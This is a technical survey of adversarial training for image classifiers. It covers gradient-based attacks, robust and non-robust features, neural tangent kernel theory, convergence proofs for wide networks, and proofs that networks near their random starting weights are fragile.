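# Adversarial training with fixed features and with learned features: kernel analyses, feature-learning analyses and what separates them

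## Adversarial training, the tangent kernel and the two training regimes

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. An image classifier that labels photographs correctly will often mislabel them after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. An input altered this way is an adversarial example. Each step of adversarial training first perturbs the training inputs to raise the classifier's loss (a measure of how badly its outputs fit the labels), then updates the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs.

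Two bodies of theory try to explain what adversarial training achieves. The first covers very wide neural networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. The second covers networks whose internal features change in response to the data, and explains robustness as a result of that change. Some results from the two theories seem to contradict each other, often because the studies measured different things.

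### The attack and the training objective

Let $f(x;w)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$ on an input $x$ with label $y$, and let $L$ be the loss. The attacker may add to $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. Researchers working on images mostly measure size by the largest change to any coordinate, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

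Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote training against this attacker as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, hardly any input has an allowed perturbation that fools the network. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the allowed set.

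For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so practitioners follow gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L\big),$$

which moves every coordinate by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible attack. A linear score also shows why invisible changes can do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a linear classifier gives each a weight of size 0.01. At radius 8/255, one coordinate can change the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them pushing the same way change it by about 0.96.

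Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size $\beta$, and after each one projects the result back into the allowed set:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t;w),y))\big).$$

Adversarial training runs this attack on each training input, treats the result as an ordinary training example and takes a gradient step on the weights. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD is a good approximation, though they acknowledged that it cannot exclude isolated worse perturbations that gradient methods fail to find.

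### Robust training loss and robust test error

The robust training loss is the average loss on the $n$ training points when each sits at its worst allowed perturbation, or at the one a given attack finds:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;w),y_i\big).$$

The robust test error is the probability that the model misclassifies some allowed perturbation of a new input drawn from the same source as the training data. Robust accuracy is one minus this error.

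A proof that adversarial training drives the robust training loss to zero does not determine the robust test error, so a theorem about successful robust training and a theorem about fragile networks can both be true of the same model. In practice, robust test accuracy can fall while the robust training loss keeps decreasing, which is called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this pattern for a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained against ten-step PGD. Its robust test accuracy peaks right after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls substantially as training continues.

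Measured robustness also depends on the attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% as the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at radius 8/255, but a stronger attack has since lowered that model's robust accuracy to 73.10%. The top entry is now an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% robust accuracy, and an ordinarily trained one scores 0.0%. Outside the leaderboard, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized model without adversarial training, but this result is not directly comparable because it uses an attack protocol for randomized models.

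### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Why should an accurate classifier be so fragile at all? An influential answer puts much of the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function $g$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

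$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

and it is a robust feature if the correlation survives the attacker,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with room to spare, while an allowed perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label.

In a simple example, an input has two coordinates, and an attacker can shift each by up to 0.03. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest. Its correlation with the label, measured as the average of their product, is 0.8, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.77. The second coordinate always equals 0.01 times the label. Rescaled to variance one, it has a correlation of 1, but a shift of 0.03 turns 0.01 into −0.02 and lowers the rescaled correlation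 to −2. The second coordinate is therefore useful in ordinary training but harmful in adversarial training.

Real images do not come with labelled coordinates, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a faintly altered dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on these pairs still did well on unmodified test images. When the target classes were chosen at random, the perturbation was almost the only connection between image and label, so it must have contained patterns that predict the class in real images. In a second experiment, they started from unrelated images and altered them to match the internal representation of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the resulting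 images produced some robustness, but almost none when an ordinary network was used to build them.

The first experiment's result also holds outside natural images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five medical tasks and beat chance on all of them, reaching 59.24% accuracy on one where chance was 11%. The second experiment's result looks weaker. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reran that experiment on CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the "robust" images gave 2.0% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found adversarial examples that fool the attacked network but not copies of it trained from other random initializations. These examples seem to depend on one network's particular weights, so non-robust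 features in the data explain much of the fragility but probably not all of it.

### Deriving the tangent kernel

These definitions concern the data. The tangent kernel describes what training does with a particular network, and it follows from a first-order expansion in the weights. Near the starting weights $w_0$,

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)^\top (w-w_0).$$

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors, and write $r_i=f(x_i;w)-y_i$ for the error on training point $i$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i r_i\nabla_w f(x_i;w)$. By the same kind of expansion, now around the current weights, the output at any input $x$ changes by approximately

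$$-\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,r_i,\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w)^\top\,\nabla_w f(x';w).$$

The function $\Theta$ is the tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. Fixing the error on one image changes the output on a second image if the gradients at the two point in similar directions, and has no effect on it if they are orthogonal.

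In a finite network, the gradients depend on the current weights, so the kernel changes during training. The kernel computed at a given moment is called the empirical tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function. This function depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the labels. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant over any finite training time in which the accumulated error signal stays bounded. The restriction to finite time matters in adversarial training when the attacker keeps the errors from shrinking to zero.

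With a constant kernel, training has an exact solution. Let $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their labels. For very small learning rates and outputs that start at zero, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, give the output after time $t$ as

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\big)\,Y.$$

The matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points. Along an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue $\mu$, the training error shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\mu t}$. At $\eta t=1$, the error has fallen by more than 99.99% along a direction with eigenvalue 10, but by only about 10% along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1. The same eigenvectors supply the kernel features, which are used to split one classifier's output into robust and non-robust parts.

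The formula treats the training inputs as fixed. Adversarial training recomputes them at every step against the current weights, so the points at which $\Theta$ is evaluated change even if the function $\Theta$ does not. A convergence proof for adversarial training has to control how both the inputs and the weights change.

### Why the weights stay near their start

Width is one route to a constant kernel, and the underlying cause is more general. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced it to the scale of the model's output. Suppose the output has to travel a distance $D$ to fit the labels, the gradient with respect to the weights has size $G$, and the second derivative, which governs how quickly the gradient changes, has size $H$. The weights must then move by roughly $D/G$. Over that distance the gradient changes by about $HD/G$, which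 as a fraction of its original size is

$$\kappa=\frac{H\,D}{G^2}.$$

When $\kappa$ is far below one, the network fits its labels before its gradients change much. Multiplying the output by a constant $\alpha$, with the initial output held at zero, scales both $G$ and $H$ by $\alpha$ and leaves $D$ unchanged, so $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues proved the corresponding result for gradient training over a fixed time: the weights move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$, and the outputs differ from those of the linearized model by the same order.

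The one-weight model $f(x;w)=\alpha\,(e^{wx}-1)$ illustrates this. Training starts at $w=0$, where the output is zero for every input, and fits one point, $x=1$ with label 1. The weight that fits it is $w=\ln(1+1/\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $\alpha x e^{wx}$, so the kernel between the inputs 1 and 2, divided by $\alpha^2$, equals 2 at the start of training.

| Output scale $\alpha$ | Weight that fits the label | Growth of the gradient at $x=1$ | Kernel between 1 and 2 after training, divided by $\alpha^2$ | Output at the unseen input $x=2$ |
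|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | × 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.0953 | × 1.1 | 2.66 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | × 1.01 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| linearized model | $1/\alpha$ | × 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the model fits the training point exactly, but the output at input 2 varies. At scale 1, the kernel grows eightfold during training and the output at input 2 is 3. At scale 100, the weight hardly moves and the output is within 1% of the straight-line approximation.

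Great width has the same effect under the usual initialization. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons whose contributions are summed with a factor $1/\sqrt m$, the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron's weights is of order $1/\sqrt m$. To change the output by 1, each neuron's weights need to move by only about $1/\sqrt m$, which is a thousandth for a million neurons. These small movements add up, so the output can change substantially while each neuron stays nearly the same.

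The training regime depends as much on the factor in front as on the number of neurons. With $1/m$ in place of $1/\sqrt m$, Chizat and colleagues' bound on $\kappa$ no longer goes to zero, and the neurons keep moving however many there are. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "wide" alone which regime a theorem is about.

### What it means to learn no features

Training is in the lazy regime when the weights stay this close to their initial values. The network's output is then closely approximated by a weighted sum of the entries of $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$. These entries are functions of the input, and together they form the feature map, which the random initial weights fix before training begins. Training chooses only the coefficients $w-w_0$, and in this sense a lazy network learns no features. Training still adjusts the weights of every layer, and the output can still be a highly nonlinear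 function of the input because the entries of the feature map are themselves nonlinear.

In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden weights change substantially, which changes the gradients. Two images that are unrelated under the initial kernel may end up similar, or the reverse. One can also stop training such a network partway, compute its empirical tangent kernel and train a kernel method with it. The features are fixed from then on, but the earlier training has shaped them. Several robustness experiments use this method, so they don't belong with the theory of infinitely wide networks, even though both involve a fixed kernel.

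On clean CIFAR-10 images, Chizat and colleagues got test accuracies of 56.7% and 61.7% from two widened networks forced into the lazy regime, while the same architectures trained normally reached 91.0% and 89.7%. This gap overstates the disadvantage of fixed features, because the lazy networks fitted only 55.0% and 61.0% of their training data, an optimization failure that Chizat and colleagues attribute to badly conditioned linearized models. Other methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Still, lazy training poorly describes how practical networks get their accuracy. Zhao (2026) similarly writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a lazy-regime theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning.

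Adversarial training of a lazy network changes only the coefficients on its fixed features. It can shift weight from non-robust features to robust ones, but however long it runs, it cannot learn a robust feature that no combination of the initial gradients can express. In a feature-learning network, adversarial training can also change the feature map.

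## Proofs that adversarial training converges near its starting weights

Two papers proved that a wide enough lazy network can bring the robust training loss close to zero by reweighting its fixed features. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof, which requires a width that grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed that exponential growth for training points that are far enough apart. Both papers use $\varepsilon$ for the target loss and a separate symbol for the perturbation radius, which is $\rho$ in the second paper.

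### Why the ordinary convergence proofs fail

The standard convergence proof for ordinary training considers $n$ fixed inputs. In a wide enough network, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at these inputs are linearly independent, and they remain so near the starting weights. A large loss therefore implies a large loss gradient, and each small step reduces the loss by a fixed fraction. The proof requires the loss to change smoothly with the weights.

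In adversarial training the inputs depend on the weights too. Write $A(w,x)$ for the input that the attack returns when it starts from $x$ and faces a network with weights $w$. The loss on the attacked inputs is

$$L_A(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f(A(w,x_i);w),\,y_i\big),$$

and it can jump. Suppose that, for a single weight $w$, the loss at the shifted input $x+s$ is $0.5+ws+0.2s^3$, and the attack is one FGSM step of radius 1. The slope at $s=0$ is $w$. If $w$ is slightly above zero, FGSM moves to $s=1$ and finds a loss of about 0.7. If $w$ is slightly below zero, it moves to $s=-1$ and finds about 0.3. The true worst case is near 0.7 on both sides, so the jump comes from the attack. A perfect attacker would remove the jumps but leave kinks, at weights where two perturbations tie for worst.

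A second mismatch is that the weight update treats the attacked inputs as constants even though they depend on $w$, so in general it isn't a gradient step on $L_A$. Gao and colleagues therefore needed an argument that does not require the loss to fall at every step.

### The attacker as an opponent in a repeated game

They took it from online learning, the theory of making decisions one after another against losses that an opponent chooses. In round $t$ the learner holds weights $w_t$. The opponent attacks them and obtains the inputs $x_i^t=A(w_t,x_i)$, which then stay frozen for the rest of the round. This fixes a loss function for the round,

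$$\ell_t(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f(x_i^t;w),\,y_i\big).$$

The learner incurs the loss $\ell_t(w_t)$, which equals $L_A(w_t)$, and takes a gradient step on $\ell_t$. Then the opponent chooses a new loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of a fixed $w_*$ over the same rounds, where $w_*$ is the most robust network near the starting weights.

Freezing the inputs removes the discontinuity. Within a round, the weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs at fixed points, and near the start those outputs are almost linear in the weights. If the loss is convex in the output, it is then almost convex in the weights:

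$$\ell_t(w_*)\;\ge\;\ell_t(w_t)+\nabla\ell_t(w_t)^\top(w_*-w_t)-\xi,$$

where the error $\xi$ shrinks as the width grows. Now follow the distance to $w_*$ through one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w_*\|^2=\|w_t-w_*\|^2+2\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(w_t)^\top(w_*-w_t)+\eta^2\|\nabla\ell_t(w_t)\|^2.$$

By near-convexity, the middle term is at most $-2\eta\,(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w_*)-\xi)$. So when the loss at $w_t$ is much higher than the loss at $w_*$, the update moves the weights closer to $w_*$.

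Only one step uses the fact that the opponent is an attacker. The attack selects the frozen inputs to increase the loss at $w_t$, but they are still allowed perturbations of the training points. So $\ell_t(w_*)\le L_{\text{rob}}(w_*)$ in every round, where $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the training loss under the worst allowed perturbations.

Let $D$ be the starting distance to $w_*$ and $G$ a bound on the size of the gradients. Adding up $T$ rounds gives

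$$\frac1T\sum_{t}L_A(w_t)\;\le\;L_{\text{rob}}(w_*)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}+\xi.$$

The distance to $w_*$ can't fall below zero, so the learner's loss can't stay much higher than that of $w_*$ forever. With $D=G=1$ and negligible $\xi$, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps bring the average loss to within 0.1 of $L_{\text{rob}}(w_*)$. Halving that gap takes four times as many steps. The bound holds even if the attack changes erratically from round to round, because it doesn't depend on how one round's loss function relates to the next.

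### The theorem for deep networks

Gao and colleagues first applied the argument to fully connected networks of width $m$ with $H$ trained layers and ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. All inputs and perturbations lie on the unit sphere. The first and last layers stay at their random initial values. After every gradient step, a projection returns each trained weight matrix to within $R/\sqrt m$ of its starting value, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. $B(R)$ denotes the set of weights within this limit.

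Their Theorem 4.1 requires a width of

$$m\;\ge\;\max\Big(\Theta\big(R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^{7}\big),\;\Theta(d^2)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and a learning rate of order $\varepsilon/(mH^2)$. After a number of steps of order $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$, with high probability,

$$\min_{t\le T}L_A(w_t)\;\le\;\min_{w\in B(R)}L_{\text{rob}}(w)+\varepsilon.$$

The region $B(R)$ is tiny. A trained matrix starts with a norm of about $\sqrt{2m}$, so with $m = 10^6$ neurons per layer and $R = 10$, it can change by at most about seven millionths of that norm.

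The proofs for ordinary training establish near-linearity only at the $n$ training points, but adversarial training needs it at all of the infinitely many inputs the attack could return. Gao and colleagues observed that a small shift of the input affects the later layers exactly as a small change to the first trained matrix would. This let them reuse the known bounds on a fine grid of points covering the sphere.

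The required width is polynomial in all its parameters, but the powers are high. With $H=2$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first expression is about $6.6\times10^{11}$ before any constants. The bound also gets worse with depth, which the paper lists among its limitations. A more basic problem is that the guarantee is relative to the best network in $B(R)$. If no network there is robust, the right-hand side is large and the theorem guarantees very little.

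### Two-layer networks and the existence of a robust classifier

To get an absolute guarantee, Gao and colleagues turned to networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons come in pairs:

$$f(x;w)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m/2}a_r\big[\sigma(u_r^\top x)-\sigma(\bar u_r^\top x)\big],\qquad a_r=\pm1.$$

Both members of a pair start with the same random weights, $u_r=\bar u_r$, and their contributions cancel, so the initial output is zero for every input. The network still keeps all of its tangent features, because when $u_r$ and $\bar u_r$ move in opposite directions, the two changes in output add up.

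With a smooth activation $\sigma$, this version needs no projection. If the weights leave a region somewhat larger than $B(R)$, they have moved away from $w_*$, and by the distance inequality this can only happen if the loss came within $\varepsilon$ of the target at an earlier step. If they stay inside the region, the regret bound applies as before. The required width is of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, with a learning rate of order $\varepsilon$ and about $\sqrt m/\eta$ steps. Gao and colleagues conjecture that deep networks don't need the projection in practice either.

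What remains is to show that a robust network exists near the start, and here they rely on Assumption 5.2. It concerns the kernel's function space, which consists of all weighted sums of kernel comparisons with fixed points, together with their limits. The assumption is that for every $\varepsilon>0$ this space contains a function $g$ with

$$|g(x_i')-y_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every training point } x_i \text{ and every allowed perturbation } x_i'.$$

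Given such a $g$, they approximate it with finitely many random neurons and turn the coefficients into small movements, in opposite directions, of the two neurons in each pair. This gives a network with worst-case loss at most $\varepsilon$ whose weights are within distance $R$ of their starting values. $R$ depends on the data, the perturbations and $\varepsilon$, but not on the width. The convergence theorem then gives $\min_t L_A(w_t)\le\varepsilon$ with probability 0.99.

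As a claim about existence, the assumption is mild. If the perturbation sets of differently labelled points don't overlap, some continuous function takes the right value on each set, and many kernels can approximate any continuous function on the sphere. The difficulty is how large the coefficients must be, since they determine $R$ and hence the width. For the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$, Gao and colleagues replaced the assumption with a direct proof and obtained a width of order

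$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,d+1}}\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

times a constant that depends on the data and the perturbations. With CIFAR-10's $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first factor is $10^{3073}$. They offer the result only as qualitative guidance.

### How much capacity robust fitting needs

Gao and colleagues studied whether some of this width is unavoidable, using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. They considered classes that can fit any $n$ points with any labels, provided the points lie more than two perturbation radii apart. If the labels have to be right only at the points themselves, a class of four-layer networks can do this with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$. Any class that can always give the right label throughout the ball around each point, as a robust fit requires, has a VC dimension of at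 least order $nd$.

The proof packs many points into few balls. It places $n/2$ clusters far apart, each with $d$ points extremely close together, one along each coordinate direction. However the points in a cluster are labelled, a plane separates the positive ones from the negative ones. A large ball's surface is almost flat at the scale of a cluster, so one ball on each side of the plane can enclose all the points with one label. A class that can robustly fit the resulting $n$ balls can therefore produce any labelling of the $nd/2$ points. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million and $n\log n$ is about 540,000, ignoring constants.

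The result depends, though, on the two balls in each cluster nearly touching. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) measures the radius as a fraction $r$ of half the smallest distance between differently labelled points, so the balls touch at $r=1$. Its lower bound on the VC dimension is of order $n/(1-r^2)$, which reaches $nd$ only when $r\ge\sqrt{1-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10's dimension, that means $r$ above 0.9998. At $r=0.5$ the bound is only of order $n$.

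Kim and colleagues also proved that, for some datasets, robust fitting at a moderate radius $r$ still requires at least $r^2\min(n-1,d)$ neurons in the first hidden layer, which comes to 768 for $r=0.5$ and $d=3{,}072$. For very small radii, below $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, a robust fit needs no more parameters than an ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors. These results support the common observation that adversarial training works better with larger networks. But the bounds are far below $10^{3073}$ neurons, and they concern which networks exist, not whether training would find them.

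### Removing the dimension from the exponent

Zhang and colleagues kept the online-learning argument but replaced the proof that a robust network exists. Their network has one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU neurons with biases, and training changes only the hidden weights. Each input has norm 1 and a last coordinate of 1/2; inputs can always be padded to meet these conditions. The attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$.

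Their extra condition is separation. Every two training points must lie at least $\delta$ apart, and the parameter $\gamma$ must satisfy

$$\gamma\le\delta(\delta-2\rho).$$

The product $\delta(\delta-2\rho)$ comes from comparing inner products. For unit vectors, $\|u-v\|^2=2-2u^\top v$. A perturbed copy of $x_j$ lies within $\rho$ of $x_j$ and at least $\delta-\rho$ from every other training point, so its inner product is at least $1-\rho^2/2$ with $x_j$ and at most $1-(\delta-\rho)^2/2$ with any other training point. These bounds differ by $\delta(\delta-2\rho)/2$.

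A function that switches from 0 to 1 inside this gap can tell which training point a perturbed input came from. Zhang and colleagues used a polynomial $q$ that is within $\varepsilon/(3n)$ of 1 above the gap and within $\varepsilon/(3n)$ of 0 below it, and set

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i^\top x).$$

For a perturbed copy of $x_j$, only the $j$th term is active. The $n$ small errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/3$, so $f^*$ returns almost exactly $y_j$.

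The next step is to build $f^*$ from the network's starting features. Every hidden neuron has a random on/off gate, open when $u_r^\top x+b_r\ge0$. An earlier approximation result expresses a polynomial of $x_i^\top x$ as an average over infinitely many such gates, each with a bounded coefficient. A wide network samples enough gates to approximate that average. The existence proof changes only the last coordinate of each neuron's weight vector. Every input has 1/2 as its last coordinate, so this change only sets the coefficient of the neuron's gate.

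Gao and colleagues had to approximate a general function of $d$ variables, whose size in the kernel's space can grow exponentially with $d$. Each term of $f^*$ depends only on the inner product with one training point, which removes one source of exponential width. Another source is the need to show that the network stays close to its linearized version at every point of the sphere at once, since a fine grid on the sphere has exponentially many points. Zhang and colleagues showed that the approximation fails at any given point with probability at most $\exp(-\Omega(m^{1/3}))$, which is small enough that a width polynomial in $d$ suffices for the approximation to hold on the whole grid.

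Their Theorem 4.1 then requires a width of

$$m\ge\mathrm{poly}\big(d,\,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}\big)$$

and guarantees $\min_tL_A(w_t)\le\varepsilon$, with no projection step. The number of steps is of order $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is itself a polynomial in $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$.

### What the exponent costs

Zhang and colleagues defend the separation condition by noting that random points of the required form lie about $\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$ apart in high dimension, while $\rho$ is usually at most 1/20. Rounding down to $\delta=1.2$ with $\rho=0.05$ gives

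$$\gamma=1.2\times(1.2-0.1)=1.32,\qquad 1/\gamma\approx0.76.$$

The exponent is below one, so $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ is smaller than $n/\varepsilon$. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is about 21,000. The number rises very quickly as the points get closer:

| Smallest distance $\delta$ | Radius $\rho$ | $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma$ | $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.76 | $2\times10^{4}$ |
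| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.3 | $10^{19}$ |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 16.7 | $10^{95}$ |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 11.1 | $2\times10^{63}$ |

The last row has no attacker, but the required width is still enormous. Theory for ordinary training requires only a width polynomial in $1/\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues point out that their construction doesn't recover this polynomial bound, and they leave the improvement open.

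The radius in the table is realistic. For a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1, the usual attack of 8/255 changes the image by at most about 6% of its Euclidean norm. The distance $\gamma$ is harder to defend because it is a minimum over all pairs, including pairs with the same label, so two near-duplicate images can push it towards zero. Zhang and colleagues plotted nearest-neighbour distances for 500 random CIFAR-10 training images and concluded that probably only a very small fraction of images have close neighbours. They suggest leaving those images out and counting them as errors.

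Even in the first row, the word "polynomial" hides a lot. The degree of $q$ is at most

$$D_q=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 309 here, and the bound on its coefficients grows like $2^{6D_q}$. This is where the exponent $1/\gamma$ comes from, since 2 raised to a multiple of $D_q$ is a power of $n/\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/\gamma$. The width in the proof has to exceed $2^{12D_q}$, or more than $10^{1100}$ neurons. A cleverer polynomial would not help much, because a known lower bound on the degree nearly matches the one they use.

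Both theorems therefore require networks far wider than anyone could build. Zhang and colleagues improve on the earlier result in how the required width grows with the input dimension. When the side length of the images doubles, giving 12,288 coordinates, the factor in Gao and colleagues' bound rises from $10^{3073}$ to $10^{12289}$. At the same $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, Zhang and colleagues' bound is multiplied by only a fixed power of four.

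### What low robust training loss leaves open

Both theorems bound $L_A$, the loss against the attack used in training. When that attack always finds the worst perturbation, as PGD probably comes close to doing, $L_A$ is the robust training loss. But if the attack does nothing, $L_A$ is the ordinary training loss, and the theorems guarantee nothing about robustness. Gao and colleagues list protection against attacks not used in training as an open problem.

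Neither theorem bounds the robust test error, and no such bound could follow from these assumptions, because the separation condition does not depend on the labels. If every CIFAR-10 image were labeled by a coin toss, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues would still hold, with the same width and number of steps. The trained network would fit these random labels robustly, but no classifier can beat chance on new images labeled the same way.

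Bounding test error takes more than a convergence proof, and later papers do it in different ways. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, again used the tangent kernel to bound both clean and robust test error. The robust bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix that combines attacked training inputs with inputs that carry the adversarial noise twice. Wang, Zhang and Arora instead made an assumption about the data distribution and proved that two-layer networks can fit noisy data through adversarial training and still generalize well under moderate attacks.

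Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, dropped the distributional assumption and analyzed training outside the lazy regime. At large width, early stopping keeps their generalization bound from growing too large. Stopping time also matters in the lazy regime. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, contrast Gao and colleagues' convergence result with a 2025 proof that prolonged adversarial training eventually degrades robustness. The convergence theorems are consistent with this proof because they guarantee only that the loss is low at some step within a set number of steps.

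Convergence results also exist for other architectures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that the training loss of an adversarially trained transformer falls below $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

The proofs work only because the network learns almost no features. In the analysis of Zhang and colleagues, at most order $nm^{7/8}$ of the $m$ neurons differ from their starting on/off state on the attacked inputs at any given step. This is a fraction of order $n/m^{1/8}$ of all neurons, which goes to zero as the width grows. Robust fitting of the training set therefore doesn't require the hidden features to change, at least at these extreme widths. The fitting takes place near the random starting weights, which seems to contradict another theorem that networks in the same neighbourhood are easy to attack.

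## A proof that networks near random starting weights are fragile

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved the theorem that seems to contradict those convergence results. It covers two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, with inputs of length 1 and $d$ coordinates. Such a network can classify clean inputs almost perfectly, yet moving an input by one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ flips the prediction for nearly every input. The theorem assumes nothing about the training algorithm, so it applies to adversarial training too.

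### Random networks before any training

The reason is easiest to see in a random linear function. Let the score of an input $x$ of length 1 be $w^\top x$, where the entries of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians. The score is then also standard Gaussian, so its size is around 1. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$, whose length is about $\sqrt d$. A step of length $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient direction that moves the score toward zero therefore changes the score by about 1. This flips the sign about two times in three, and a step three times as long almost always does. A 28 × 28 image has $d=784$, so the shorter step is 1/28 of the input's length.

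Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks with random weights, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. For two-layer networks wider than the input, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. This is because the network is nearly linear over distances much shorter than the input's length, though it may be complicated over longer ones. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed depth. They found that some limit on depth is necessary because a deep enough random network computes an almost constant function.

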